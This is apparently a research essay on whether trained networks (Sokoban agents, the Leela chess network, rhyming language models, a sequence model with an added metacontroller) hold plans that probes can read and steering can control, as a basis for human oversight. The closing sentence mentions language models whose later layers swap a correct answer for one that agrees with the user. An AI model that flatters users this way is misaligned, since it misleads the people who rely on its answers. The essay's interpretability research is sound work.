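*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes HRM's two states more simply. The slow state is the model's current answer, encoded, and the fast state is its intermediate work. On this account, editing the slow state would change the output by revising a draft answer, not by choosing a strategy. A smaller model built on this idea uses one network to update both states. It solved 87.4% of a set of hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. With a separate network for each state, it solved 82.4%.

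The smaller model still kept two states, and merging them without other changes cut its score to 71.9%. This was the best evidence that some division was necessary. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, have since built a model with a single state. Some parts of that state change quickly and others slowly, and the model reads its answer only from the slow parts. It beat the two-state model by 3.8 points on the Sudokus and matched it on mazes. They argue that the slow state in the two-state model had helped by delaying and filtering what reached the answer, which kept the model from memorising its training puzzles. The difference in speed was therefore useful, but it did not require a separate planner.

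All these experiments trained a new model without the hierarchy, so they show that a slow module is unnecessary for a good score, but the slow module in a trained HRM might still direct the fast one. The control test would require altering the slow state of a trained model partway through a puzzle and checking whether the fast module then pursued a different line of solution. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM tends to stay at the first stable state it reaches, even when that state corresponds to a wrong answer, which gives some reason to doubt that the test would reveal much strategy.

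### An upper level too fast for a person

In other systems, the upper level clearly selects what the lower level does, but a person could not take the upper level's place. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that flew a simulated F-16 fighter in a competition run by the US military's research agency. The agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and came second among the competing programs.

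The agent has three lower-level policies. The first manoeuvres into a position behind the opponent that is hard to escape. The second takes the shots that do the most damage, even if they leave it exposed. The third shoots more cautiously and tries to keep its advantage. Pope and colleagues trained each policy on its own reward and then froze it. An upper level, the policy selector, learned to choose among them. Against every opponent, the agent with the selector won at least as often as the best single policy.

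This design does well on several of the tests. An observer can see which policy is active, and switching to another changes how the aircraft flies. Because the lower policies are frozen, engineers can train a new selector or add another policy without retraining the existing ones.

The selector is hard to count as a separable strategic layer because each of its choices lasts only a tenth of a second before it chooses again. The lower policies act 50 times a second, and the selector chooses after every fifth action, so it can make 3,000 choices in a fight that runs the full 300 seconds. Berner and colleagues put a typical human reaction to something seen at about 250 milliseconds, which is enough time for the selector to make at least two more choices.

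The selector may pick the same policy many times in a row, so some of its choices last longer than a tenth of a second. A person would need more time for each choice, so it matters how much worse the agent would do if every choice had to last longer. An experimenter could measure this by holding each choice for five seconds, the time the selector takes to make 50 decisions, and counting the wins. If the agent won nearly as often, a pilot could perhaps make the choices. If it won much less often, the selector's work would be closer to steering than to strategy.

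Pope and colleagues made the slower choices before the fight began. They decided which three styles of flying the agent would have, how much a close shot should count in each, and how heavily the selector should weigh damage dealt against damage received. Someone who wanted a more cautious agent could change the selector's reward and retrain it while leaving the lower policies as they were. Training a selector took up to a week, so a person could change its priorities between fights but not during one.

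## Plans found inside networks trained end to end

The fighter agent has a selector that was built as a separate part, so nobody had to search for it. A network trained end to end has no such part. One learning process adjusts all its weights together to improve the final output. Any plan the network contains is somewhere among its activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. Researchers have looked for plans by reading these activations and by changing them.

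### Why reading is not enough

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score

l_k = w_k · h

where h is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights the probe has learned for that answer. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Suppose h is (2, −1), the weights for "left" are (1, 0.5) and the weights for "never" are (0.5, −1). "Left" scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and "never" scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the probe predicts "never".

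A probe can succeed even if the network has no plan. The probe may compute the answer itself from information about the present situation. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and compare the results. The future may also be easy to predict. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later outputs, but the task requires no planning. Finally, the probe may detect information that has no effect on what the network does.

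To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they set some activations to zero. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a list of numbers to the activations, which can be the probe's own weights:

h ← h + w_k

In the example above, adding the weights for "left" changes h to (3, −0.5). "Left" now scores 2.75 and "never" scores 2, so the probe's prediction changes to "left". That change follows from the arithmetic, so the experiment is informative only because we don't know in advance whether the network will then go left or carry on as before.

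### Routes inside a puzzle-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. The agent is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The memory in each layer is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or any component designed for planning.

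Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. Probes that used only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than probes that used the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its prediction for each square at that square. When they drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

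As the network computes, it extends several routes at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one puzzle, the decoded plan began as a direct but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. In another, the plan switched a box to a different target.

Extra computation improved the plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers. With each pass, the probes predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. Agents of this kind also solve more puzzles when they have extra time, and the ability to benefit from it appeared at about the same point in training as plans that the probes could read.

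The agent might still never use these plans, so Bush and colleagues tested this by editing them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. They steered the squares of the short route towards "never" and one square at the start of the long route towards the direction of that route. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with the weights of untrained probes. The table shows the success rates.

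| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, untrained probe | Box's path | Box's path, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the untrained probes, but the trained probes did much better overall. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the agent's decoded plan also changed to follow the long route. The researchers had set only one arrow on that route, and the network filled in the rest. But they had to repeat the "never" edits at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would have kept to the new route after a single edit.

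### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another agent of the same design, trained on 10-by-10 boards. The agent's layers have 96 channels in total, each with one number for every square. They labelled 59 of them path channels. A path channel for moving boxes right, for example, has high values on the squares from which the agent will push a box right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second box's direction until the first box has passed.

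The network builds a plan in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a piece of path and erase it if it leads nowhere.
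4. If a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until the slightly stronger one wins.

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. This reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The agent therefore relies on keeping its plan from one move to the next, although it can rebuild part of the plan.

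They also compared path channels with probes by using each to try to make the agent take a particular move other than the one it had chosen. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe trained on box movements. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Both were low partly because the channels for these movements have no effect while the agent is pushing a box. The probes did worse because they also weighted channels that only correlated with the plan, so a probe that reads a plan accurately can be a poor guide to where to change it.

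The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so it learned to favour short routes. But the values in the path channels do not reflect a route's length. The agent usually chooses a short route because the route's two ends meet first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The path channels therefore contain the route the agent chose, but no record of why it prefers short ones.

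### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban agent can take several steps to form a plan, but a network that plays chess may have to choose its move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) stud ​ies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, with the program's usual search through possible continuations switched off. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

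"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela Chess Zero, while choosing its first move, also represents the third move in the line, which it would play after the opponent's reply. The test uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, each with one winning line of play. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

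Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, first making one change to the position, such as removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In one of the middle layers, copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed, reduced the log odds by only 0.55. They also found one component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

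Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in the same network. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, though higher than for a random network, and how much a future move mattered depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz also found signs that the network considers alternative lines, since disrupting the squares in one line often led it to choose the first move of the alternative.

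A network can contain a plan and still not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the network's final output was a different move. They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that look-ahead was working much as usual. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

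The later layers favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering added 519 correct solutions and removed 129. The network's training method would have put 93.1% of the weight on the winning move on average, so misstated training goals did not cause the errors. Caution presumably served the network well in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it was a mistake. Anyone who had found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it determined the move would have wrongly predicted the network's move in all these puzzles.

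### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could start a line of verse without a planned ending. In 2025 Anthropic published evidence that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme in advance. After a first line in which a man saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen write that the researchers found a representation of "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme and shaped the words before it. When the researchers changed such representations, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

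Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two conditions. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). For example, a model that is going to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" must first write "an".

In tests of Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" when the upcoming noun required it. Suppressing the representation of the noun made the models less likely to write "an", and strengthening it made them more likely to. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar results for 23 models, in which steering towards a noun also changed the article before it.

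Rhymes require a longer plan, and the Qwen-3 models did much less planning for them. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the end of the first line to steer it towards a different rhyme, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. It mostly started the second line without preparing for its end, then used the first line to find the rhyming sound near the end.

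Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how misleading a probe would have been here. They tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later. They then patched the activations at the line break with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme, and did the same at the last word of the first line for comparison. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers.

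| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information the probe had found at the line break. The other models continued to rely on the rhyming word itself as they wrote. In those models, the information may have reached the line break only because they attend to the previous word there. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five components that copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They used only five pairs of poems, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma and the others is very large.

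*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no sign of a rhyme plan at the line break in several smaller open models. Changing the activations there affected the next token, but the effect faded before the end of the line. These models seem to choose the rhyme when they reach it. This is consistent with planning appearing only in larger models, which the study could not test.

### A controller added to a network that predicts actions

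In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a team at Google attached a new upper level to a trained network, rather than editing individual plans as in the earlier work. The network was a sequence model, which learns to predict what comes next, as a language model does. It was trained on recordings of agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. The agent moved around a grid in one version and was a simulated four-legged robot in the other. The recordings did not include the agents' goals.

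The network nevertheless learned to represent them. In the grid, a probe in the middle layers identified the agent's current subgoal about half the time. Guessing among the four possible subgoals would have been right about a quarter of the time. The team then trained a controller for each subgoal, a small set of weights that modifies the network's activations:

h ← h + Uh

where U is the controller's table of weights. With the right controller switched on, the network headed for that subgoal and handled the individual movements itself. By switching controllers in the right order, the team got it to complete tasks that were longer than any in its training and combined subgoals in new orders. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from the middle almost to the end. By the last layers, the network has presumably already turned the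 subgoal into a movement.

These first controllers needed labels for the subgoals. The team therefore built a second network, the metacontroller, that learns to produce controllers without labels. At each step it proposes a new code for a controller, z̃_t, and mixes it with the previous code:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

If β is near 0, the current controller stays in place, and if β is near 1, the new one replaces it. The metacontroller learned to keep β near 0 most of the time and to switch when the agent in the recording moved on to its next subgoal. It could therefore hold a subgoal for as long as necessary, unlike HIRO's manager, which chose at fixed intervals. During this training, the metacontroller could use the whole recording, including the agent's later actions. The team then replaced the part that used later steps with a policy that could use only the past, and trained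 this policy by reinforcement learning to choose the codes.

On the hardest tasks, the agent received a reward only if it visited every place in the right order. The sequence model had about a one-in-a-million chance of doing this by choosing actions in its usual way. Standard fine-tuning, which adjusts the model based on which actions earned a reward, therefore had almost nothing to learn from and did not succeed within a million attempts. Learning to choose codes succeeded, except in a version that had to pick a new code at every step.

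The researchers added the upper level of this system, a metacontroller. The original network represented subgoals but had no part that could combine them in new ways to earn a reward. The method also depended on keeping the original network fixed while the metacontroller trained. When the team trained the two together, most runs produced a controller that switched only once, at the very start.

Individual codes were less reliable than the whole system's success might suggest. The team took codes that had been active when the robot reached a certain colour and inserted them partway through new runs. This raised the share of runs in which the robot reached that colour from 23% to 36%. For a move between two places that never followed each other in training, the share rose from 10% to 24%. The team sampled these codes at random from other layouts, so codes selected or trained for the purpose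 might work better.

### The four cases compared

The table shows how each case fares on the four tests for a separable strategic layer.

| Test | Sokoban agent | Chess network | Language models writing rhymes | Sequence model with added controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | routes of the agent and boxes | the player's next move but one, in selected puzzles | the coming rhyme, in larger models | the current subgoal, about half the time in the grid |
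| Control | the agent takes the edited route in 56–99% of tests | disrupting a future move affects the present one, but later layers can override the plan | strong at the line break in one of 14 open models | strong with trained controllers, modest with reused codes |
| Persistence | the memory keeps routes from move to move | none, because the network starts afresh at each move | to the end of the line | until the metacontroller switches |
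| Replacement | for routes, if the edits continue | not shown | for the rhyme of one line | for new orders of familiar subgoals |

The sequence model comes closest to passing all four tests, but with a part that researchers built for the purpose. The Sokoban agent does best among the networks without additions. The chess network's lack of persistence doesn't make it play badly, because it can work out a good move again every time, like the traveller who follows a list of what to do in each state.

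### Whether a plan of moves is a strategy

A route through a Sokoban level is long-range in one respect, since it can cover everything the agent will do until the puzzle is solved. It also includes choices a person might call strategic, such as which box goes to which target. Bush and colleagues changed the route by closing one way and pointing to the start of another, without having to dictate every step, much as a passenger might ask a driver to avoid the motorway.

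But these edits changed only the route, and the Sokoban agent still tries to get the boxes onto the targets. Its preference for short routes is also outside the plan, in the weights that extend paths. A person who took over the path channels could redirect a box, but would have to keep working against preferences that training had built into the rest of the network.

Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mainly mark the positions of targets, with some marking boxes and the agent. A more demanding test would be to mark an empty square as a target in those channels, leave the path channels alone, and check whether the agent works out its own way to deliver a box there. If it did, a person could set at least this kind of goal and leave the planning to the network.

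In chess, a preference for safety is more like strategy than a three-move line is, because it affects play in many positions. Sandmann and colleagues could change this preference in a network with a single adjustment. The adjustment changed only a general tendency, so a person could not use it to choose an attack on one side of the board or aim for a particular endgame. It lasts only while someone keeps applying it, and it made the network worse on some puzzles.

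### From small networks to large agents

There are reasons to expect larger networks to contain plans too. Leela's developers trained it to win at chess rather than to demonstrate look-ahead. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a second kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. Among the language models, larger ones tended to have more information at the line break and to be better at planning forward.

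Size alone isn't enough, since Llama-3.1-70B made no use of the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did. The kind of training may matter more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training gives a model little incentive to plan, because it always sees the correct previous word, even when it failed to prepare for the next one. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes. The Sokoban agent learned this way, as do many language-model agents, so experiments with couplets may underestimate how much those agents plan.

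Plans would be harder to find in a language-model agent fixing a program or arranging a journey. The Sokoban and chess networks have activations for every square of a board, so researchers could guess where a plan would be and check the guess against the moves that followed. A language-model agent's activations are not laid out this way, and its goals may not correspond to any single word. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Hanna and Ameisen also found that their models used different mechanisms for articles and for rhymes. If planning in large agents is similarly piecemeal, anyone who wanted to take over the strategy might have to find and edit a separate mechanism for each kind of task.

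An agent also records some of its longer-range choices in the plans and notes it writes, which are easy to read but only partly govern what it does. To look for the rest, Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broad action, such as making a certain suggestion, and tracing which activations caused it. Their method needs an additional trained model for each network, and few of these exist for large open models. Any goal found this way would still have to pass the control test. Sandmann and colleagues point to language models whose middle layers contain the right answer, while later layers replace it with one that agrees with the user.
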